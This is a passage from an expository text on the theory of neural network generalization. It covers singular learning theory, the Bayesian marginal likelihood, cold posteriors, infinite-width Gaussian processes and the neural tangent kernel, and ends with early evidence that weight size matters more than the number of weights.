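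Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the data constrain every direction to second order. All other models are singular, and neural networks are among them. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with such models by measuring volumes instead of curvatures. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give a version for a single minimum. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss lies within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor, it shrinks as

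$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is unrelated to the curvatures $\lambda_a$ above. A quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions has a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and so a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives a regular model $\lambda = d/2$. Lau and colleagues compare two losses that each depend on two weights. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the region is a disc and $\lambda = 1$, while for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but the other region's area only tenfold.

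This exponent enters the evidence because, with $n$ examples, most of the posterior lies on weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. They take up a share of the prior that shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$, which acts as the Occam factor. Near a minimum $w^*$ with training loss $L_n(w^*)$, this gives

$$-\log P(D \mid H) \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

For a regular model, the last term is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. For a network with a million weights, that would be $500{,}000\log n$, but the true coefficient of $\log n$ can be far smaller.

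The learning coefficient can also differ from one minimum to another in the same network. If one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 10, it holds more of the posterior as long as $0.01\,n < 10\log n$, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient holds more at any large sample size. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. This preference for simplicity comes from the geometry of the network, so nobody has to write it into the prior. However, the theorem is about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent doesn't draw its weights from the posterior.

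### Estimates in trained networks

Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of network, including deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinear function. Researchers estimate the coefficient for larger networks.

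Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights $w^*$ and let them wander. Each step follows the gradient of the loss and adds random noise, while a spring-like term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the bar denotes the average over the weights visited. If wandering hardly raises the loss, the coefficient is small. The estimates agreed well with theory on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each step into the next) all led to lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most runs brought the training loss close to zero. The coefficient thus distinguished between solutions that the training loss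 could not. Since the training settings changed both quantities together, the experiment leaves open whether a low coefficient is the reason for the better accuracy.

Other groups have since applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give reason to doubt that such estimates measure what they are meant to. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, the usual sampler moves each weight by several times that weight's size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer samples near the trained solution. Pulling the weights back toward that solution strongly enough to prevent this makes the estimate reflect little besides the prior.

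Ji and colleagues also proved that when the loss is quadratic, the estimate equals half of MacKay's effective number of parameters. To find out how much the estimate adds to ordinary curvature, they kept the sampler within the region where predictions stay the same and measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the model at 154 points in training, using a bracket-matching task. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much the model relied on that component (median correlation 0.51), though much of this was a trend common to the whole model. These measurements concern where a skill is located in the network and don't test whether solutions with a low coefficient generalize better at this scale.

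### When evidence and generalization disagree

MacKay's missing link between evidence and generalization became a practical matter when researchers revived his method for choosing modern architectures. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argued that the two answer different questions. One can write the evidence as a product of predictions,

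$$P(D \mid H) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},H),$$

in which the model predicts each example from those before it. The last factors resemble the task of predicting new data after training. The first ones show how well the model guesses when it has seen almost nothing, and they count just as much.

Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this problem with sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves up to order 9, whose amplitudes fell off quickly with the order. They then compared a model with waves up to order 3 to one with waves up to order 9, giving every amplitude the same prior width. The larger model came much closer to the true function, and it predicted new points better once fitted to about 50. Yet its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, so the data were over ten billion times less probable under the larger model. The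 smaller model had the higher evidence until the data reached 297 points. The Gaussian formula for the evidence is exact here because both models are linear in their amplitudes, so approximation error can't explain the result.

MacKay might have answered, with some justification, that the prior was wrong. When Lotfi and colleagues made the prior widths decrease with the order, as the true amplitudes did, the larger model predicted well at all sample sizes. But an engineer who already knows how the amplitudes behave needs the evidence less.

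Lotfi and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 25 convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With a narrow prior on the weights, architectures with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As they widened the prior, this correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. Fitting a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again, much as MacKay had found with his decay rates. With a single fitted width, the correlation stayed negative for the plain convolutional networks.

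Some of this failure may come from the Gaussian approximation, which captures only one peak of a posterior that has many. In a toy model whose prediction is $\sin(w)$, the posterior repeats every $2\pi$. Widening the prior brings in more peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The approximation counts only one peak, so its estimate of the evidence falls steadily.

Something like the Sure Thing also happens in practice. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the mean function of a prior and trained the network to maximize the evidence. The resulting prior fit the training points but predicted badly elsewhere.

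As a partial remedy, they proposed leaving out the early factors and scoring a model only on the later examples, given the earlier ones. This conditional evidence ranked the two wave models correctly and correlated with accuracy across architectures whatever the prior width, except for some large, overconfident networks. It also resembles testing on held-out data, which MacKay had hoped to avoid. Kirsch (2024), in *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, questioned how well it works in deep learning.

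### Cold posteriors

Bayesian theory also recommends a way to predict: average the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. If the posterior captures the preference that makes networks generalize, this average should do at least as well as a single trained network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did worse. They sampled weights from

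$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where the temperature $T = 1$ gives the true posterior. A temperature of $1/10$ amounts to counting every example ten times and narrowing the prior accordingly. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the average at $T = 1$ was less accurate than one network trained by SGD. Below $T = 1/10$ the average improved greatly, and even at $T = 1/10{,}000$ it beat the single network. On film reviews, where another network had to tell praise from criticism, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect.

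They first suspected the sampler. They tested it on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, where $T = 1$ has to be best. The results were best at $T = 1$, and they matched those of a slower method without the suspected bias. They then looked at the prior. Networks with random weights drawn from the standard Gaussian prior put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an implausible prior assumption about photographs. Changing the width of the prior did not remove the effect, and it grew stronger in deeper or wider networks.

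Two replies offered other explanations. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that the standard set-up assumes far too much noise in the labels. People who relabelled the photographs would nearly always agree with the existing labels, and cooling the posterior is a rough way to account for that. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, got near-optimal results at $T = 1$ and concluded that the effect came largely from data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues had used augmentation on CIFAR-10 but not on the film reviews. The effect also persisted without augmentation in a modified image network, though they described that experiment as slightly inconclusive. Augmentation probably explains much of the effect on images, but it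 cannot explain the effect on the film reviews.

The dispute matters for the search because sampling from the posterior doesn't follow the path of ordinary training. If the posterior average at $T = 1$ predicts well, as Izmailov and colleagues found, then much of the useful inductive bias must lie in the architecture and the prior. A prior on weights affects predictions only through the functions it makes likely. Radford Neal had worked out in the 1990s what those functions look like in an infinitely wide network.

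## Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

People may expect the function a network learns to be smooth, but they rarely have expectations about individual weights. Neal (1996) therefore studied the prior over functions in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, which grew out of a 1994 technical report. He showed that, with suitably scaled weights, this prior approaches a definite limit as the number of hidden units grows, so a Bayesian does not need to keep the network small to avoid overfitting.

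In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams (1996) argued that a model should reflect what one believes about the problem, and that this belief gives no reason to choose a network's size by counting the training data. This contradicted the rule of ten examples per weight.

### The limit for one hidden layer

Take a network with $H$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(u_j \cdot x),$$

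where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $x$ includes a constant entry of 1, so that $u_j$ contains the unit's offset. Draw $b$ and the output weights $v_j$ independently, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$. Draw each unit's input weights $u_j$ independently from one common distribution.

At any fixed input, $f(x)$ is then $b$ plus a sum of $H$ independent terms with the same distribution. The variance of this sum would grow with $H$, so Neal set the variance of the output weights to $\sigma_v^2 = \omega^2/H$. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to Gaussian when $H$ is large. The theorem also applies to several inputs at once, because each hidden unit adds an independent vector of values, one for each input. As $H$ goes to infinity, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian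 process.

A mean function and a covariance function, or kernel, specify a Gaussian process completely. Here the mean is zero. The cross terms between different units average out, which leaves

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\phi(u\cdot x)\,\phi(u\cdot x')\big].$$

The kernel measures how closely the outputs at two inputs vary together.

Neal's argument established that this limit exists but gave no formula for the kernel. Williams supplied one for two kinds of unit. If $\phi$ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and the input weights are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average is

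$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2x^\top\Sigma x'}{\sqrt{(1+2x^\top\Sigma x)(1+2x'^\top\Sigma x')}}.$$

With equal variances for the input weights, this is close to $1 - 2\theta/\pi$ for inputs far from the origin, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction and $-1$ for inputs in opposite directions, because these lie on opposite sides of nearly every unit's boundary. The response of Williams's other units is a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma_g$ around a random centre. As the centres spread out, the kernel approaches a multiple of $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/4\sigma_g^2)$, which depends only on the distance between the inputs.

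Williams also checked how wide a finite network must be to behave like its infinite-width limit. On problems with one input, a network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, though sometimes ten were enough.

### How a kernel interpolates

Suppose there are $n$ training labels $y$, with noise of variance $s^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs and $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each of them. The average prediction is

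$$\bar f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

This takes about $n^3$ operations and involves no weights, so, as Williams remarked, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. For example, with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/4)$ at distance $d$, no noise, and a single training point with label 2, the prediction is 1.56 at distance 1 from that point, 0.74 at distance 2, and 0.04 at distance 4, close to the prior mean of zero.

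The kernel's eigenfunctions show which functions the process prefers. These are patterns $\psi_i$ that the kernel reproduces up to a factor,

$$\int k(x,x')\,\psi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda_i\,\psi_i(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of that pattern's amplitude in a random function drawn from the process. After $n$ examples, the process has recovered roughly a share

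$$\frac{n\lambda_i}{n\lambda_i + s^2}$$

of a pattern present in the data. With $s^2 = 0.1$ and 100 examples, this is 99% for a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 but only 9% for one with eigenvalue 0.0001. The second pattern needs about 10,000 examples to reach 91%. MacKay's effective number of parameters adds up fractions of the same form.

When a kernel depends only on distance and the inputs are spread evenly, the patterns are waves. For kernels like the Gaussian, the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises, so the process learns low-frequency waves from few examples and needs far more for high-frequency ones. This is why its predictions are smooth. The degree of smoothness depends on the network. Neal found that Gaussian output weights can give functions that are smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, the path of a particle jostled at random.

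Without noise, the process fits every label exactly, and its average prediction is the function that minimizes $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$ among all those that fit, where $c_i$ is the amplitude of pattern $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. For the same amplitude, a pattern with a smaller eigenvalue adds more to this sum. The process will therefore generalize well if the true function consists mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, and otherwise it will need a lot of data.

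### MacKay's objection

*Dive into Deep Learning* credits Neal's result with turning machine-learning researchers away from neural networks and towards Gaussian processes. MacKay questioned this shift in 1998, asking, "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?" (quoted in *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015). People had hoped that networks would discover useful features in data by adjusting their hidden units. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel uses infinitely many features, but they are all fixed before it is fitted to any data.

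The infinite-width limit removes feature learning because each hidden unit accounts for only about $1/H$ of the output's variance, so the data barely constrain any single unit. In a finite network with two outputs, both outputs use the same hidden units, so features learned for one task can help with the other. In the limit, the two outputs have zero covariance and are jointly Gaussian, which makes them independent, so examples of one task don't help with the other. Neal had noticed that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian lead to quite different functions. Under such priors, a few units with very large weights can account for a noticeable share of the output at any width.

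Winther (2000), in *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, calculated how many examples a Gaussian process and a finite Bayesian network each need to learn a function that is itself a two-layer network. The Gaussian process generally needs on the order of $d^s$ examples to learn features of order $s$ in $d$ inputs, while the finite network needs about as many as it has weights. With 100 inputs and third-order features, the Gaussian process needs about a million examples, while a finite network with ten hidden units needs roughly a thousand. The comparison favours the finite network because the target has exactly the form it can represent.

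Wilson and colleagues fed the features learned by a deep network into a Gaussian process and trained the two together. On 53,500 examples from CT scans, the combination had an error of 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.41 for a deep network alone and 7.13 for a Gaussian process with the usual Gaussian-shaped kernel. Much of the poor performance blamed on Gaussian processes came from the kernels people usually chose. A better kernel reduced the plain Gaussian process's error on the CT data to 0.59. On a data set about Parkinson's disease, a plain Gaussian process with a flexible kernel had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.31 for the network.

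### Deep networks in the limit

Interest in the limit revived when two groups extended it to networks with many layers. The units of the first hidden layer send independent Gaussian processes to the next one, so the central limit theorem applies again. Each layer's kernel follows from the one before:

$$k^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian with the covariances that $k^{l-1}$ assigns to $x$ and $x'$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the scaled variance of the weights. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived this by widening one layer after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for layers that widen together. That is harder, because at any finite width the signals entering a layer are only approximately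 Gaussian.

The kernel, and therefore the inductive bias, depends on the network's depth and the spread of its weights. In deep tanh networks, small weights produce nearly the same output for all inputs, while large weights produce dissimilar outputs even for similar inputs. In both cases, the kernel no longer reflects which inputs resemble each other. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy was highest near the boundary between these two cases.

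They also compared the Gaussian process with fully connected networks trained by gradient descent, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For ReLU units the test accuracies were:

| Training data | Trained network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 92.52% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, 50,000 images | 98.64% | 98.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 32.25% | 36.08% |
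| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 45.45% | 47.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 images | 53.13% | 55.66% |

Lee and colleagues saw no clear advantage from learned features. In a separate experiment with 180 networks that all fit CIFAR-10 perfectly, the widest consistently generalized best, which is consistent with Neal's view of size. Matthews and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with finite Bayesian networks and found close agreement on five of six small data sets. But fully connected networks are a poor choice for photographs, and convolutional networks already exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10. The table therefore leaves open whether learned features matter in the networks people actually use.

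### The neural tangent kernel

Predicting with this Gaussian process corresponds to training only the output weights of a wide network and leaving its hidden units random. Ordinary training changes all the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a very wide network trained this way still behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, though the kernel differs from that of the Gaussian process.

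Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the sum of squared errors. The weights follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

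$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at another. These equations hold at any width, but in general $\Theta$ depends on the weights and changes during training.

To find out what width does, write a network with one hidden layer as $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_j v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)$, with weights of ordinary size. Taking the derivatives gives

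$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\Big[\phi(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi(u_j\cdot x') + v_j^2\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

The first term comes from training the output weights and gives the Gaussian-process kernel again. The second comes from training the hidden units. The kernel stays fixed for the following reasons:

1. At the start, $\Theta$ is an average over $H$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a value that does not depend on the random draw.
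2. The output's slope with respect to each weight is about $1/\sqrt H$, so in a fixed training time each weight moves only about that far.
3. A movement of $1/\sqrt H$ times a slope of $1/\sqrt H$ changes the output by $1/H$. There are on the order of $H$ weights, so together they can still fit the data.
4. Each term in the average for $\Theta$ changes by only about $1/\sqrt H$, and so does the average. With 10,000 hidden units that is about one part in a hundred, and in the limit it is zero.

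The reasoning is circular as it stands, since the weights move little only if the error shrinks steadily, which requires a stable kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to assume a stable kernel, prove that the weights move little, and then use the small movement and the large width to confirm the assumption.

With $\Theta$ fixed, training follows a linear equation, and the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. At time 5, a component with eigenvalue 1 has lost over 99% of its error, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 has lost about 5%. Stopping early therefore keeps the patterns with large eigenvalues and leaves out most of the rest. Jacot and colleagues offered this as a reason why early stopping helps. If training starts from an output of zero and runs to the end, the network's prediction is the noise-free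 interpolation formula above, with $\Theta$ in place of $k$. This solution has the smallest kernel norm of all perfect fits, even though the loss contains no penalty term.

### Kernels against finite networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, showed how to compute the tangent kernel exactly for convolutional networks. With 11 layers and an average over all positions in the image, their kernel reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That was 10 percentage points above the best earlier Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and only about 5 or 6 points below finite networks of the same architecture. For a fair comparison, they trained the finite networks without data augmentation or batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

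Compared with the 56% of Lee and colleagues' fully connected process, these results suggest that much of a convolutional network's advantage on photographs comes from its architecture, since the convolutional kernels gain most of it without learning any features. The remaining gap between the kernels and finite networks may understate the benefit of learned features, because the comparison leaves out techniques that help finite networks reach much higher accuracy. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that the infinite-width kernel can perform quite poorly next to finite networks, and attributes this to the finite networks' ability to learn features. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that with a frozen kernel nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome, and conclude that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning."

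The frozen kernel, however, depends on the scaling as well as the width. If the network's output is divided by $H$ instead of $\sqrt H$, each unit contributes so little that the network can fit the data only if typical weights move by an amount that does not shrink with width. This movement changes the hidden units and therefore the kernel. The infinite-width limit under this scaling is called the mean-field limit. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that studying it requires following an evolving distribution of weights, which is much harder than analysing a fixed kernel. In deep networks, the standard mean-field scaling also makes signals or gradients vanish. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, preserves feature learning as width grows, and how later work extended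 it to unlimited depth.

Another approach drops the infinite-width limit and examines the kernel at the trained weights. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses this kernel to explain why a network's effective dimension, a relative of MacKay's effective number of parameters, can fall during training, which a fixed kernel cannot explain. If the kernel's eigenvalues change during training, the network's inductive bias comes partly from the data, and a ranking of functions made before training will not match the bias of the trained network.

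Neal's conclusion about network size still holds despite this criticism, because the infinite-width limits that preserve feature learning also allow infinitely many hidden units. In Neal's limit, the variance of each output weight shrinks as $1/H$, so the sum of their squares stays near $\omega^2$ at any width. His prior therefore restricts the total size of the output weights without restricting their number.

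## Evidence that the size of the weights matters more than their number

Engineers who trained networks by gradient descent often had no prior like Neal's to limit the total size of the weights. Many of their large networks still did not overfit, although they should have under the rule of ten examples per weight. In 1991 Martin and Pittman, who worked on hand-printed letters and digits, found only "marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity improved generalization. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles call this the earliest such report they knew of. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked, in a commentary on refereeing for the NIPS conference, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) quotes him and describes the question as still relevant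 28 years later.

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi trained "student" networks on random inputs and the outputs that a "teacher" network gave for them. The teacher had 20 inputs, ten hidden units and random weights. The students had ten to 50 hidden units, so all of them could in principle copy the teacher exactly, and the larger ones had more weights than they needed. Yet with 2,000 or 20,000 training examples, students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on new data. With 200 examples, fewer than the 221 weights of the smallest student, students with 30 hidden units did best, though all the students predicted poorly.

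A test on photographs gave a similar result. The networks had to tell ten people apart after training on five pictures of each. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 for every training picture. The largest made the fewest mistakes on new pictures, and doubling the training time hardly changed the results.

These experiments do not show that extra weights are harmless once a network fits its data, because none of the students reached zero training error, although a solution with zero error existed for each of them. Lawrence and colleagues expected that if training had found the perfect solution in the ten-unit network, any larger network would have done worse. On this reading, the extra units mainly helped gradient descent get past poor local minima and flat stretches of the loss. The larger students' advantage also shrank when Lawrence and colleagues compared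 the best runs instead of the averages.

The next experiment in *Lessons in Neural Network Training* (1997) is harder to explain by ease of training alone. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi fitted a polynomial and a network to 21 noisy points from a sine curve. The polynomial, of order 20, fitted the points very well but was far off between them, while the network, with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, stayed reasonably close to the curve. With only six points, though, a network with three hidden units already overfitted. They suspected that the size of the weights was involved, because training starts from small weights and may get stuck before they grow large. In the teacher–student task, the trained weights also tended to be smaller in larger student networks.

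Caruana and colleagues extended the tests to seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car, with 100 to 1,000 training examples each. They used early stopping and trained networks with two to 800 hidden units and up to about 100,000 weights. Oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Performance suffered more when a network was slightly too small than when it was far too large.

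To find out why, they followed a network with 800 hidden units as it learned to pronounce text. They had already saved the best version of several smaller networks, and after each pass through the data they measured how much the large network's predictions differed from those of each saved network. The large network's predictions came closest first to those of the network with 10 hidden units, then to those of the one with 25, then the one with 50, and so on. Early stopping can therefore leave a large network with a function much like one that a smaller network would have learned. Caruana and colleagues explained that the weights start small and take many updates to grow, so training first reaches the functions that small weights can express.

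The training algorithm also mattered. Conjugate gradient is faster than gradient descent and uses information about the curvature of the loss to choose its search directions. On a curve-fitting problem with 20 points, it reached a lower training error than gradient descent but overfitted significantly. Gradient descent typically produced smaller weights.

### A bound that ignores the number of weights

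The classical theory treats a network's answer on a training example as either right or wrong. But the network's output is a real number, and when the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, its sign gives the predicted label and its magnitude shows how far the network is from changing its answer. Bartlett (1997), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, used this magnitude to prove a different kind of bound, and published the full proofs in a 1998 journal article.

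Choose a margin $\gamma$, and count a training example as an error unless the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least $\gamma$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, every network in the class then very probably satisfies

$$\text{true risk} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with margin below } \gamma \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{D(\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The fat-shattering dimension $D(\gamma)$ is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every labelling with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Each point has its own fixed threshold. For every labelling, some function in the class must lie at least $\gamma$ above the threshold at the points labelled $+1$ and at least $\gamma$ below it at the others. VC dimension doesn't require a margin, so it can be infinite when $D(\gamma)$ is finite.

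For a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, let $A$ be the largest total that the absolute values of the output weights may reach. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, Bartlett found

$$D(\gamma) \le \frac{A^2 d}{\gamma^2}.$$

The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. His proof uses a lemma, credited to the mathematician Bernard Maurey, that a short average can approximate a long weighted sum. If each hidden unit's output lies between $-1$ and $1$ and $A = 10$, an average of $k$ suitably chosen units, each multiplied by $+10$ or $-10$, reproduces the network's output with a mean squared error of at most $100/k$. With 400 units the typical error is at most 0.5, whether the original network had a thousand hidden units or a million. Reaching accuracy $\gamma$ takes about $A^2/\gamma^2$ units with $d$ input weights each, which gives the bound.

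Replacing each hidden unit with two copies, each with half its output weight, doubles the number of weights but doesn't change the function or $A$. Multiplying all the output weights by ten multiplies both $A$ and the margins by ten, so only the ratio $A/\gamma$ matters. Training on squared error helps produce margins because it pushes the outputs towards $+1$ and $-1$. If the mean squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a margin below 0.5.

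The bound on $D$ gets much worse with depth. If a network has $L$ layers and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most $A$, the bound grows like $A^{L(L+1)}$. With five layers, doubling $A$ multiplies the bound by $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why networks generalize with fewer examples than weights, provided that training achieves a small error with small weights. He took the theorem as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small. The theorem does not explain why training would find small weights without these methods. Caruana and colleagues offered the partial explanation that weights take time to grow, but this applies best to networks whose training stops early.

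### Wide networks trained to zero error

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks until they fitted the data perfectly, with no penalty on the weights. They used networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the images reduced to 100 pixels. The usual loss for classifiers never reaches zero, because a network that gets every label right can always lower it further by scaling up its weights. They therefore altered the loss slightly so that it is exactly zero once the correct label's score leads every other score by 13.

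On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to classify all 50,000 training images correctly. Test error kept falling as the network grew wider than this, although by the classical account it should start to rise once the fit cannot improve. Each hidden unit had 110 weights, 100 from the pixels and ten to the labels, so networks with 455 or more hidden units had more weights than training images. Even at those sizes the test error did not rise. CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern, but later experiments with other networks and data found that test error can peak near the size that just fits the data before it falls again.

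To test whether wider networks did better only because the true labels were too complicated for narrow ones, Neyshabur and colleagues replaced the labels with ones a small network could produce. They trained a network with four hidden units on all of MNIST, including the test images, and replaced every label with that network's prediction. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 16 hidden units. A small network could now represent the labels exactly, so adding units could not improve the best available function. They then trained networks of different widths on 2,000 of the relabelled images and averaged the results over five runs. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero.

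Next they changed 5% of these labels at random, to see whether wide networks would use their spare capacity to fit the noise and generalize worse as a result. The networks reached zero training error, fitting even the wrong labels, but did not overfit significantly, and test error again fell as width increased. In a separate test on the original labels, weight decay improved generalization slightly, and wider networks still generalized better.

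Neyshabur and colleagues also tried conjugate gradient on the full training set, without random batches, and observed almost identical behaviour, so the noise of SGD can't be the main cause. This seems to contradict Caruana and colleagues, who saw conjugate gradient overfit. But the problems were very different: Caruana and colleagues fitted a curve through 20 noisy points, while Neyshabur and colleagues classified thousands of images and mention their result only in passing. It is unclear from these two comparisons how far the bias depends on the algorithm.

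They interpreted their results to mean that the optimization leads to a solution of low complexity, perhaps one with a small norm, and that extra units make solutions of even lower complexity available. They also wrote that for large networks the vast majority of perfect fits "would horribly overfit". They did not measure this, but it matters, because if most of the weight settings that fit the data give functions that predict well, the optimizer is much less important in explaining why trained networks predict well.

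A result from computational complexity gave Neyshabur and colleagues another reason to look beyond the size of the network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every problem that a network with one hidden layer and very few units can solve perfectly, even if the algorithm may fit a much larger network or another kind of model. So the existence of a small network that solves a task doesn't explain why gradient descent can learn the task. Real data must have some further property that makes them learnable, and Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that they have a good representation with a small norm.

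### Rank and trace norm

They supported this suggestion with an analogy to a simpler model. If the hidden units pass on their inputs unchanged, without a nonlinear function, the network just multiplies its input by a matrix $W = VU^\top$, where $U$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $V$ the weights out of them. With $H$ hidden units, $W$ has rank at most $H$, so limiting the number of units means limiting the rank. Limiting the size of the weights means limiting another quantity, the trace norm,

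$$\lVert W\rVert_{\text{tr}} = \min_{W = VU^\top} \tfrac12\big(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\lVert U\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $U$.

The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 4 and trace norm 10.3, while one with singular values 10 and 10 has rank 2 and trace norm 20. The first matrix is therefore simpler by trace norm, even though its rank is higher.

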